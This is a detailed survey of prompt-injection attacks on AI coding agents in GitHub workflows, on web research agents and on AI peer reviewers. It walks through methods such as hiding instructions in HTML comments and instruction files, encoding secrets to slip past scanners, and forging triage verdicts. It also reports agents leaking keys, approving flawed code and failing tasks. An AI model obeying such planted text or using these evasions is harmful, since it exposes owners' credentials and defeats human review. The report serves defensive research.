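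The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title into the prompt and passed all of the workflow's secrets to the agent's process. Guan used the title to instruct Claude to list the running processes and their settings. Claude did so and reported the result as a security finding. The workflow then posted the finding as a comment, which contained the Anthropic key and the repository token. In the second test, a malicious issue title and a series of comments made Google's Gemini agent post its own key publicly.

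GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. It removed secrets from the agent's shell, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a credential, and limited network access to approved addresses. Guan got past all three. The shell could still read secrets from neighbouring processes, encoding the secrets hid them from the scanner, and the agent sent them out in a pull request on GitHub, which the network rules had to allow. This attack did require a person to assign the issue to Copilot first. But Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the page, so that person would have seen only a harmless request.

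The companies differed on how serious this was. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 but told Guan that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command he had used, but he pointed out that another command gives the same result. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue and later paid him $500.

Guan also notes that GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from pull requests from outsiders' forks, so the title attack works only where maintainers have chosen a trigger that shares them. This protection doesn't cover new issues. Cline's triage agent, for example, had access to its Anthropic key whenever a stranger filed an issue.

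### Instruction files in an unmerged pull request

An issue or a pull request's description reaches the model as part of the task, so it counts as user content and ranks below the owner's instructions. A stranger's pull request can also add or change an instruction file. A review workflow usually copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner before the agent starts, and some harnesses then load that file as the owner's guidance, although nobody has approved it. Anthropic's component, for example, included an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

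In GitInject, first released in June 2026 and revised since, Isbarov and colleagues compared the two methods of delivery on live workflows. For each run, their software created a new GitHub repository, installed a real workflow, filed the malicious issue or pull request, let the agent work, and then deleted the repository. It scored most attacks by what had changed on GitHub, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment. For attacks meant to mislead a reviewer, a second model assessed the review and the researchers checked each assessment.

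Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the 23 combinations in which the attack applied to the workflow, 15 succeeded. The researchers ran each combination five times with each model they tried and got the same result every time. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as severe.

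The attacks' success depended heavily on where the text was placed. Six of nine models refused every attempt to steal data or bias a review through an issue or a pull request's description, but seven of the nine obeyed attacks in instruction files. All three Gemini models refused a request for the agent's own key five times out of five when it was in a pull request's description and obeyed it five times out of five when it was in a GEMINI.md file. When the researchers reworded two of the attacks in ten ways each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, every version worked in a CLAUDE.md file and failed in a pull request's description.

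One attack tried to get bad code past Claude's review instead of stealing credentials. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values, and a CLAUDE.md file with the claim that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons. Claude called the comparison appropriate. Without the file, Claude found the flaw. An attacker might try the same kind of sabotage on training code.

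The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed both. The researchers don't read this as a trend because they tested only two attacks per model. They also used only five runs, so a model that refused every time could still obey up to 43 percent of the time, the upper limit of their 95 percent confidence interval.

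Isbarov and colleagues got their Gemini results after changing Google's workflow to a trigger that shares secrets with outside pull requests. Google documents that trigger with a security warning. They argue that an attacker could also steal the repository token or mislead a review on the safer trigger. But GitHub withholds secrets from outside pull requests on the safer trigger, and those secrets normally include the agent's model key, so many review agents presumably couldn't run on a stranger's pull request.

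The results for issues may make this route look safer than it is. Anthropic's published triage example lets anyone start the agent, as Cline's workflow did, and three Claude models running it refused every attack. Those attacks were open requests for a token or a list of private repositories. Khan only asked Claude to install a package, which looks like normal setup work, and it complied every time. He used a different model, so the comparison isn't exact, but an agent that refuses to reveal a token may still run a stranger's installer.

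### Why three simulators misjudged the attacks

Many tests of prompt injection use software that imitates the agent's tools and returns invented results instead of running its commands. To find out whether simulation works for CI agents, Isbarov and colleagues ported their attacks to three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They compared 69 *channels*, each a combination of one attack, one model and one assigned job. In live runs, the attacks succeeded in 14 channels and failed in 55.

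AgentDojo predicted only four of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 69 channels would fail. Because most did fail, those two agreed with the live results 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for AgentDojo, even though they missed every working attack.

The errors occurred because the simulators left out details of the runner. When a workflow copies a repository, GitHub's standard tool writes the repository token into a settings file. On a real runner, a model that follows an instruction to print that file reveals the token. In the simulators the file doesn't exist, so the same model prints nothing and the test counts the attack as failed. The opposite error occurred when a simulator let the agent send data to an outside address that a real runner would have blocked. The researchers don't blame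 the simulators, which weren't designed for CI.

A live test can also rule out an attack that looks convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested planting instructions in a failing test's error message, where an agent that repairs broken builds would read them. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved an official release's label onto unreviewed code in all five runs. The agent never started when they tried it from an outsider's account, because the workflow checks for data that GitHub leaves empty for outsiders' copies of the repository.

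### The labs' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security showed that the labs' own workflows had this weakness. He first disclosed the flaws in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the affected repositories belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and were running the companies' default configurations.

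The accounts of the talk differ on how far the researcher got at OpenAI. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, writes that the researcher stole CI secrets from the vendors' own repositories. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that an account with no special rights could run code on the runners of Anthropic's and Google's repositories by filing one issue, but that at OpenAI the same technique only hijacked the agent's next scheduled run. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* explains that Codex kept the attacker's instructions from one pass of the workflow to the next.

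Some of the flaws were in the harness. According to PointGuard AI, Gemini CLI could run commands from a settings file in the repository before its sandbox had started. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a later flaw in Claude Code that let an agent leak data by encoding it in requests to an attacker-controlled Hugging Face repository. All three companies have released mitigations, and PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when the findings were published.

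The strongest public evidence that an outsider can take over an agent run by a lab comes from issues, pull requests and comments on public repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found 43 attacks in such text, 19 of which targeted Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

A takeover of this kind is unlikely by itself to expose a lab's research. A runner for a public repository holds the secrets that the repository's jobs need, such as model keys and perhaps publishing credentials. A lab would presumably keep its training code in a private repository, where strangers can't file issues. To reach that code, an attacker would need a stolen credential that also works outside the public repository. In one GitInject test, a Cline agent running the small model GPT-4o mini listed the owner's private repositories in reply to a stranger's issue, which shows that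 a public agent's token can sometimes give access to more than its own project.

Publishing credentials may give an attacker a better route into a lab. Labs develop some of their coding agents in public, and their staff use the same products. If an attacker could use a triage agent to reach the release job, as Khan described for Cline, an altered release could reach the lab's own engineers. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a lab. Outside users would also install the altered release and might notice the problem first.

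Issue threads can also reach staff agents directly. In the invented repair example, the agent read a GitHub discussion about a library the lab depends on. An attacker could post there without touching any of the lab's repositories, and the agent might have access to private code that a triage agent never sees. But the attacker can't start that agent and has to guess which thread it will read. The text would also arrive as a tool result, which ranks lower than the user content in these tests. Labs haven't published how often their agents read such threads, so this part of the route is an inference.

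An engineer might ask an agent to review a stranger's pull request on the lab's public code. If the agent downloads the proposed version to a machine inside the lab, it could load the instruction file included in that version.

### Approving each run

The approval step that TanStack's workflow skipped can also keep an agent from starting until a maintainer approves. If the maintainer refuses, none of these attacks can work. Isbarov and colleagues didn't measure this setup because they consider it a different kind of service, one that no longer gives every newcomer an immediate answer.

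Approval also depends on how well the maintainer inspects the text, because an approved agent runs with the same text and permissions it would have had without the check. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways to deceive the person approving. An attacker can hide instructions in HTML comments or invisible characters, as Guan did with Copilot, or post something harmless and edit it after the check but before the agent reads it. A maintainer would have a better chance of catching the other attacks, since Khan's issue title was in plain view and a new CLAUDE.md shows up in the list of changed files. Even so, a busy reviewer might accept a CLAUDE.md note about which team checks what.

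Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences that keep the agent automatic, using nine attacks delivered through pull requests and five honest review jobs.

| Defence | Honest jobs completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the repository token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including shell commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
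| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of the above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four of the above | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first defence is a one-line change that had no downside in the test, so there is little reason not to use it. Deleting Markdown files removes the instruction files that the researchers tested, but agents can also load instructions from other formats, and new releases add more of them. The two attacks that got past the first three defences were a misleading pull request description and an oversized one that added about a dollar to the owner's bill each time. Limiting the agent to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks in the test, but only because they all came from strangers. It wouldn't help with a malicious file that the project had already merged.

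A lab's choice of defense depends on what the agent can reach. A maintainer can reasonably approve each run on a research repository that gets a few outside contributions a month. A popular coding tool gets too many issues for that, but an agent that only suggests labels needs neither a shell nor a publishing credential. Cline has promised that any future triage agent will be read-only and have no shell. Such an agent could still mislabel an issue, but it could not run a stranger's package. Code review is harder to protect this way, because an attacker only has to mislead the agent into approving a flaw, so someone at the lab still has to read the code before merging it.

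## Attacks found in GitHub issues from 2025 to 2026

Khan, Guan and Isbarov's team showed that a stranger's issue or pull request can take over an agent, but their tests didn't measure how often strangers try. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, released in November 2026 by Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, reports the first large count of such attempts. They searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments, along with two million READMEs, for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent still receives. They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests and four in READMEs.

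### How the count worked

Nakibly and Babo searched issues, pull requests and comments for instructions in HTML comments, which stay in the stored text but don't appear on the page. Guan's attack on Copilot also used HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo chose this method because their earlier search for suspicious phrases had returned mostly false alarms. They had searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text by repository owners and review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Of these false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match a phrase, and 41 were security discussions or tests of filters.

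About two-thirds of the material is a complete record of the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. The rest comes from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub events, and goes back to August 2025. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held roughly 2 percent of the issues that Nakibly and Babo had recorded themselves, and it has no pull request descriptions after early October 2025. The counts for the months before June 2026 are therefore minimums. The study also covers only a small sample of comments.

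After discarding the routine marks that bots leave, a program found hidden text in 4.9 million items. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model, flagged 34,448 of those as possible injections. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, kept 13,141 of the flagged items.

Many of these items came from templates that projects give contributors to fill in. A template can contain guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies it into every new issue or pull request, so the guidance appears to come from the contributor. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of the projects' templates since August 2025 and removed 7,890 items that matched. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand, looking at the repository and sometimes its code, and kept 2,281.

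Terra labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but reviewers who checked by hand agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that Terra had classed as attempts to influence an agent's writing. The reviewers could not recover attacks that either model had already dropped. Luna, which did the first screening, obeyed some of the attacks in a later experiment. The screening prompt marked the hidden text as data and told Luna not to follow it, which should have helped, but any attack that still misled Luna during screening would be missing from the count.

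### What people hide for agents to read

The 2,281 findings are about 16 per million items, close to the rate of about 13 per million pages that another team found on the open web. Few of the findings are hostile. Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party, regardless of who wrote it. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents, 11 clearly harmless tests by others, and 30 texts aimed at CI workflows that involved no agent.

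Another 345 findings are restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves. OpenHands, a group of open-source agent projects, uses a template to tell agents not to edit the section where a person vouches for the testing. A further 374 influence what an agent writes, such as a request that GitHub's Copilot review in Japanese. The largest group, 1,519 findings in 178 projects, consists of markers that projects leave for their own agents and the software that runs them.

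In one system, several agents share a queue of issues. To take an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that posted first gets the issue. From June to September 2026, the rate of markers that projects use for their own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects using them in that record grew from 11 to 69. Most of these projects are small, and the five that use them most account for 56 percent of the markers.

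Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in ten projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on a thread can type the same markers, but a forged one would work only if the software reading it didn't check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not examine the software for such checks. None of the 43 attacks copied a marker that a project uses. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic repositories on the list of attacks had no such markers in the data, so this weakness concerns small projects built around agents more than the labs' public code. A lab could also use such markers in its private repositories, where fewer people could forge them.

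### The attacks on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

The 43 attacks amount to one per 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal an agent's secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for an unrelated task, and eight were attempts to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request.

One account supplied 11 of the 16 side jobs. On 9 June it filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, demanding that any agent working on the issue first follow the account and add stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, to all its projects. These 11 attacks distort the totals. The 19 attacks on Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic (a search and security software company) make up 44 percent of all attacks, but 59 percent excluding the 11 from this account.

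The paper's list also shows that all 17 attacks on triage agents hit these six companies. Eight of the 17 were on repositories of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

| Date in 2026 | Repository | Aim | Names the agent's real tools or output fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Google's gemini-cli | Forge a verdict | Yes |
| 3 April | OpenAI's codex | Steal secrets | No |
| 4 April | OpenAI's codex | Steal secrets | No |
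| 1 June | Google's adk-python | Forge a verdict | Yes |
| 29 July | Google's gemini-cli | Forge a verdict | Yes |
| 29 July | Google's gemini-cli | Steal secrets | Yes |
| 19 August | Google's gemini-cli | Steal secrets | Yes |
| 27 August | Anthropic's claude-code-action | Forge a verdict | No |

The five attacks that name real tools or output fields were all aimed at Google. Those names appear only in a project's workflow files, so the attackers had read the files first, which takes little effort because the files are public.

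The theft attempt on gemini-cli on 29 July looked like a bug report about access keys with special characters. In a hidden comment, the attacker told the agent that finds duplicate issues that it was in maintenance mode and gave it a command for its shell tool. The command would have encoded the repository token and saved it under a name resembling the agent's normal output. GitHub hides secrets in its logs, but it would not have recognised the encoded token, so any later step that printed the saved value would have leaked it. In a simpler attack on codex on 3 April, a fake update to the labelling agent's instructions told the agent to contact an outside address and print some of its settings.

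Microsoft's agent-framework repository uses a classifier to decide whether an issue passes a security gate. One attacker hid a note falsely claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue, with an instruction to output the passing values. If the classifier had followed it, it would have not only mislabeled the issue but also let untrusted text through the gate meant to block it.

The count covers what people posted, so it can't show whether any live agent obeyed. Pillar Security found that gemini-cli's triage agent ran in a mode that approved every tool call, so a malicious issue could take it over. According to Pillar's account in SecurityWeek, an attacker could then use stolen credentials to gain full write access and change the code that Google ships to users. At least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow. Pillar reported the flaw on 16 April and Google had patched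 it by 24 April, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. The first gemini-cli attack on the list came almost six weeks before Pillar's report, though the attacker sought only a forged verdict.

The four README attacks consist of two texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One is a coded message telling language models to buy "BETA tokens". The other, which is closer to the work of an AI lab, is a hidden comment in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a project for training a model that handles images and text. The comment tells coding agents to download everything, start the software and run the training without asking the user for confirmation. The maintainers may have meant this as a convenience, but an agent that obeyed would skip the step where a person could stop it. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from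 newly created repositories and found no attacks.

### Old accounts and old issues

Repository owners' accounts posted 13 of the 43 attacks, including the 11 that one account posted to get stars. Accounts with no tie to the project posted 29 of the other 30, and whoever posted the last one has since deleted the account. The attackers did not generally use throwaway accounts. For the 35 attacks where Nakibly and Babo could check the account's age, the median was 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old.

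On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 items still contained the hidden text. One had been edited and eight had been deleted. The account seeking stars had deleted seven of those eight itself, along with their repositories. Microsoft had deleted the other one and was the only target to delete an attack. All eight attacks on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still readable. Maintainers had closed some of the attackers' issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place.

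A triage agent usually reads an issue once, when it arrives, so an old attack has probably missed its original target. But an agent checking a new report for duplicates may still read it, and a lab's coding agent may open the old thread while searching for an error message. An attacker targeting these agents would benefit if nobody removed the text.

### How many were researchers' tests

Security researchers have good reasons to test the labs' public repositories. Companies pay for reports of flaws. Google, for example, gave Guan $1,337 for the attack that made Gemini post its own key, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. A working demonstration also gets flaws fixed. Meged's research led Anthropic to issue several patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

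Six of the 43 attacks send data to services that record incoming requests, such as webhook.site. The 3 April attack on codex used one of these services. Researchers like them because a recorded request proves that the agent ran the command. Nakibly and Babo still count all six as attacks, since the same service can receive real secrets and the target can't tell whether a researcher or a thief is responsible.

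Researchers were probably behind more than six of the attacks. A researcher can also prove that an outsider controls the agent with a forged label, which doesn't require such a service. Several attacks targeted projects that pay for reports. An old account would suit a researcher who wants credit for the finding, but also an attacker who has stolen it. The two gemini-cli attacks of 29 July came at about the time Meged first disclosed flaws in that product, but the paper doesn't connect them with him, and anyone who had read his disclosure could have posted them.

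Most of the eight attacks on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could well be researchers' tests, though the texts alone aren't enough to tell. They look less like the work of a state service, which would have little reason to leave its instructions in a famous project's public issues, where a maintainer who opens the stored text can read them.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo then tested whether current models would obey the 43 attacks. They gave each model the text of the issue or pull request, short instructions for the kind of agent under attack, and four imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The software recorded each tool call without carrying it out. They ran every attack twice on each model, once complete and once without its HTML comments, for 430 runs in all.

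| Model | Obeyed the hidden text | Pointed out the attack | Returned no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 |

Luna obeyed both attacks on OpenAI's codex repository. In one, it contacted the attacker's address and printed settings and the user's identity. In the other, it printed the settings of the machine it was supposedly running on. It also applied the labels the attacker wanted on Anthropic's repository. Overall, it followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The difference may be because a request to add a label looks like a triage agent's normal work.

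The result for Luna matters because projects tend to use small, fast models for jobs that run on every new issue. The paper doesn't identify the models behind the labs' own triage agents, so the replay can't show which attacks would have worked on those agents.

The Claude models resisted the attacks, but Opus returned no answer to about half the complete items, so it also failed to do the legitimate task for them. An attacker who only wanted to stop an agent from sorting issues could exploit this. Opus still gave no answer to six items after the hidden text was removed, apparently because of something in the visible text.

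The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because each model had only one attempt per attack. A model that obeys an attack one time in ten would usually pass. The test also judged only the first response, so it could miss attacks that need several steps. Isbarov and colleagues had also found that tests with simulated tools missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub's real machines.

No model obeyed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost certain to happen, because all 43 attacks were inside HTML comments, so removing the comments also removed the instructions. The result confirms that the filter would have stopped these attacks, but it doesn't show what would happen if attackers responded by putting their instructions in visible text.

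### Filtering by author

GitHub removes HTML comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads an issue. Nakibly and Babo found no other use of this defence. Such a filter would have stopped Guan's attack on Copilot in the form he wrote it. But Nakibly and Babo advise other projects against removing all hidden text, because that would also delete the markers agents use to divide their work, the settings for automated reviewers and the notices that keep agents out of sections reserved for humans. Only 2 percent of the hidden text they found was hostile.

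They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's insiders and bots. Authorship separates attacks from markers meant for a project's own agents well. Insiders wrote 94 percent of those markers, and the projects' bots wrote another 3 percent. Every attack on the six large companies came from an outsider or an account that no longer exists.

GitHub labels each author's relationship to a project, but it labels members who keep their membership private as contributors. Nakibly and Babo had to search the projects' histories to identify these members, so a project would do better to keep its own list of trusted accounts. The filter still fails if an attacker takes over a trusted account, as happened to the maintainer of Axios.

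Untrusted text can also reach an agent through an issue filed by a trusted account. Kings Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord, turns its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent build them. One user requested a command that would secretly award them a million points, and suggested disguising the code if necessary. Because the bot filed the issue, a filter that exempts the project's bots would have kept the hidden text in it.

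The filter is designed for agents that work on their owner's repository. When a lab's coding agent reads an issue in another project, that project's members are also outsiders to the lab. The lab would have to apply its own list of trusted accounts, which would be empty for most outside projects. Removing all hidden text is simpler in these cases, since the lab's agent doesn't need another project's private markers.

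Nakibly and Babo also recommend limits that don't depend on recognising an attack. They favour restricted triage agents like the one Cline has promised, and say an agent's verdict should never be enough to open a security gate.

### Attacks outside the count

The study covers only hidden text, which excludes attacks in visible titles, such as the one that probably led to the altered Cline release. A maintainer is more likely to notice a visible instruction, but an agent that starts automatically may act on it before anyone looks.

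Nakibly and Babo's count also excludes code, commit messages (the notes that accompany each change) and instruction files. Instruction files are the most serious gap, because Isbarov and colleagues found that models obeyed attacks there much more often than in issues, and an attacker who knew this would target them.

Private repositories are also missing, including any research code the labs keep on GitHub. Attacks are presumably rarer where strangers can't post, but staff or their agents could still copy one in from outside.

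## Web pages, documentation and papers read during research

An agent doing research on the open web chooses what to read, so an attacker has to predict what it will look for, but can write almost anywhere. A triage agent, by contrast, starts when a stranger opens an issue and is given the text of that issue.

### From a question to a page

Products such as OpenAI's Deep Research can visit hundreds of pages to answer one question and then write a report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) divides this work into four stages. The agent first plans by splitting the question into smaller ones and writing search queries for each. It then sends the queries to a search engine and fetches some of the pages from the ranked results. Next, it decides which evidence to believe, and finally it writes the report. What the agent reads also shapes its next queries,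 so one page can change the direction of the research. A coding agent that searches for an error message follows a shorter version of the same process.

An attacker who plants a document on the web doesn't control the agent's search queries, which vary from run to run, or the ranking of the results. *FORGE* (2026), a study of planted documents that steer research agents, assumes that such a document must outrank the genuine results to have any effect.

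An attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well in search instead of competing to get a new page ranked. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open research systems 176 questions on 11 topics. The systems wrote different queries each time but kept retrieving the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and forum posts. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison. Pages that users can write on made up 17 to 23 percent of everything the three systems retrieved.

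The researchers then intercepted the search results and added as few as 13 words to one, recommending something they had invented, such as a restaurant. The added words reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs. When they did, the report mentioned the invented name 38 to 51 percent of the time, or in between a fifth and two-fifths of all runs. The overall figure is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports that cited the text. In these runs the agent saw only the short snippet under each search result, so an attacker's words can influence a report even if the agent never opens the page.

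The questions concerned investments, medicine, restaurants and consumer products. Nobody seems to have measured whether questions about machine learning also lead to a few editable pages. Narrow ones probably do, since an error message from one library may appear in only one GitHub thread and one forum answer. An attacker could guess which libraries a lab uses from its published code.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the full attack on OpenAI's or Google's research products, because the searches happen on the companies' servers and a test would have meant planting text on the live web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that tested poisoning on a commercial product from end to end.

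### What the agent receives and a person doesn't see

An agent's fetch tool often converts a web page to text without applying its styling, so the text can include words that a browser would hide. Site owners hide words by making them white on white or one pixel high, or by putting them behind another element. Browsers also don't display HTML comments, descriptions meant for search engines, or the HTTP headers that a server sends ahead of the page.

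The format a page is converted to affects how often models obey instructions injected into it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 100 injections from real web pages by having 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models obeyed in 3.9 percent of runs when the page had been reduced to plain text, 1.1 percent when they received its HTML code, and 0.2 percent when they received the server's complete response. Plain text removes the signs that somebody hid the words, so an instruction looks like ordinary content. But the complete response was too long for some models and caused errors in 25.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.7 percent for plain text. A snapshot of the rendered page was a good compromise, as models obeyed in 1.1 percent of runs and errors occurred in 3.5 percent.

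Papers can also contain hidden text. Software that extracts text from a PDF can pick up words that are white or too small for a person to read. Authors also upload the LaTeX source for many papers. This is the code used to generate the PDF, and it can contain comments and unused files that don't appear in the PDF. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent this source directly, so the agent could read comments that people reading the PDF wouldn't see.

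A server can also send different pages to different visitors. Programs usually identify themselves when they request a page, and according to Willison, Ayush Paul's site for extracting a Claude user's name showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetch tool. An engineer who opened the same link in a browser would not have seen the instructions. An attacker who knew the network addresses of a lab's agents could presumably show malicious text to that lab alone.

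### Injections on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

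*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites a rate of 13 per million for the open web, which appears to be based on this combined total. But the Censys and Shodan results came from targeted searches, so they shouldn't count towards a rate. Common Crawl alone has 12,075 injections, or about ten per million addresses, and they come from only 285 sites. Much of the text is copied, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the combined total.

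| Apparent motive | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
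| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

The study counts some injections under more than one motive. Most injections target the crawlers and scrapers that collect pages in bulk, and the study's list of targets has no category for coding agents. Just over half are in HTTP headers, so an agent that reads only the page's text never receives them. The disruptive group includes 157 injections with commands that could do real damage if an agent with a shell obeyed them, such as commands to delete files or database tables.

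Site operators wrote 80.6 percent of the injections found in Common Crawl, and visitors who left comments wrote 1.8 percent. Attackers may alter other people's pages more often than these figures suggest, because a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss injections worded as ordinary recommendations, such as the 13 words in Zhang's test.

Google published a similar study of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One page sent AI visitors to a second page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the visitor's files. Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and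 saw few signs of attackers using the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

The malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of a trend, because Google doesn't give the starting number of cases and the period is only three months. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, since agents can now do more and attackers can automate their own work.

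Both studies would miss most of what a careful attacker might do, because they relied on known phrases and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that the archive also can't capture a page that a server shows only to certain agents. We can conclude from the low counts that crude attacks are rare and mostly aimed at other systems, but we can learn very little from them about attacks on one lab.

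### Hidden prompts in papers

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their own papers to influence reviewers who use AI. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a press investigation that found such text in 17 papers, mostly in computer science, with lead authors from 14 institutions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv. At least ten asked for a positive review, while others supplied praise for the model to repeat.

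These early prompts may not have achieved much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them, an instruction to write a positive review with no negatives, by placing it in white text at the end of a paper. The model still mentioned negatives, and it gave a high rating both with and without the hidden text.

The strongest evidence that hidden text in a PDF can steer a model comes from a trap that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set for reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers hid text in every submitted PDF instructing the model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by chance. They caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total,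 and rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers.

Nobody knows how many reviewers used a model without getting caught, so the 795 reviews don't give a success rate. When the organisers tested the method shortly before the deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. That instruction was harmless and fitted the task of writing a review. A model might well refuse a hidden instruction to run a command or leak a file, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to those cases.

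NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used the same method in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the prompts because he converts papers to Word, which made some of the prompts visible. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. An automatic filter could make the same mistake, since hidden instructions in a PDF may now come from the conference. This matters to AI labs if their staff review for these conferences and ask an agent to help explain a submission.

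Authors who hide prompts now risk punishment. ICLR, a third machine learning conference, counts a hidden prompt as attempted collusion, and if the prompt produces a favourable AI-written review, both the author and the reviewer are responsible. arXiv has acted against a different problem, unchecked text from a language model, such as invented references. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit it risk a year's suspension, and The Decoder adds that their later papers must pass peer review before arXiv will take them. Neither account mentions a rule against text written for a model to read. Penalties would do little to deter an attacker who posts a paper under an invented name.

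Authors can also sway AI reviewers without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) surveys studies in which rewording an abstract without changing its meaning raised the paper's scores, and one in which models favourably reviewed papers reporting experiments that never took place. It also notes that some AI reviewers resist manipulation much better than others.

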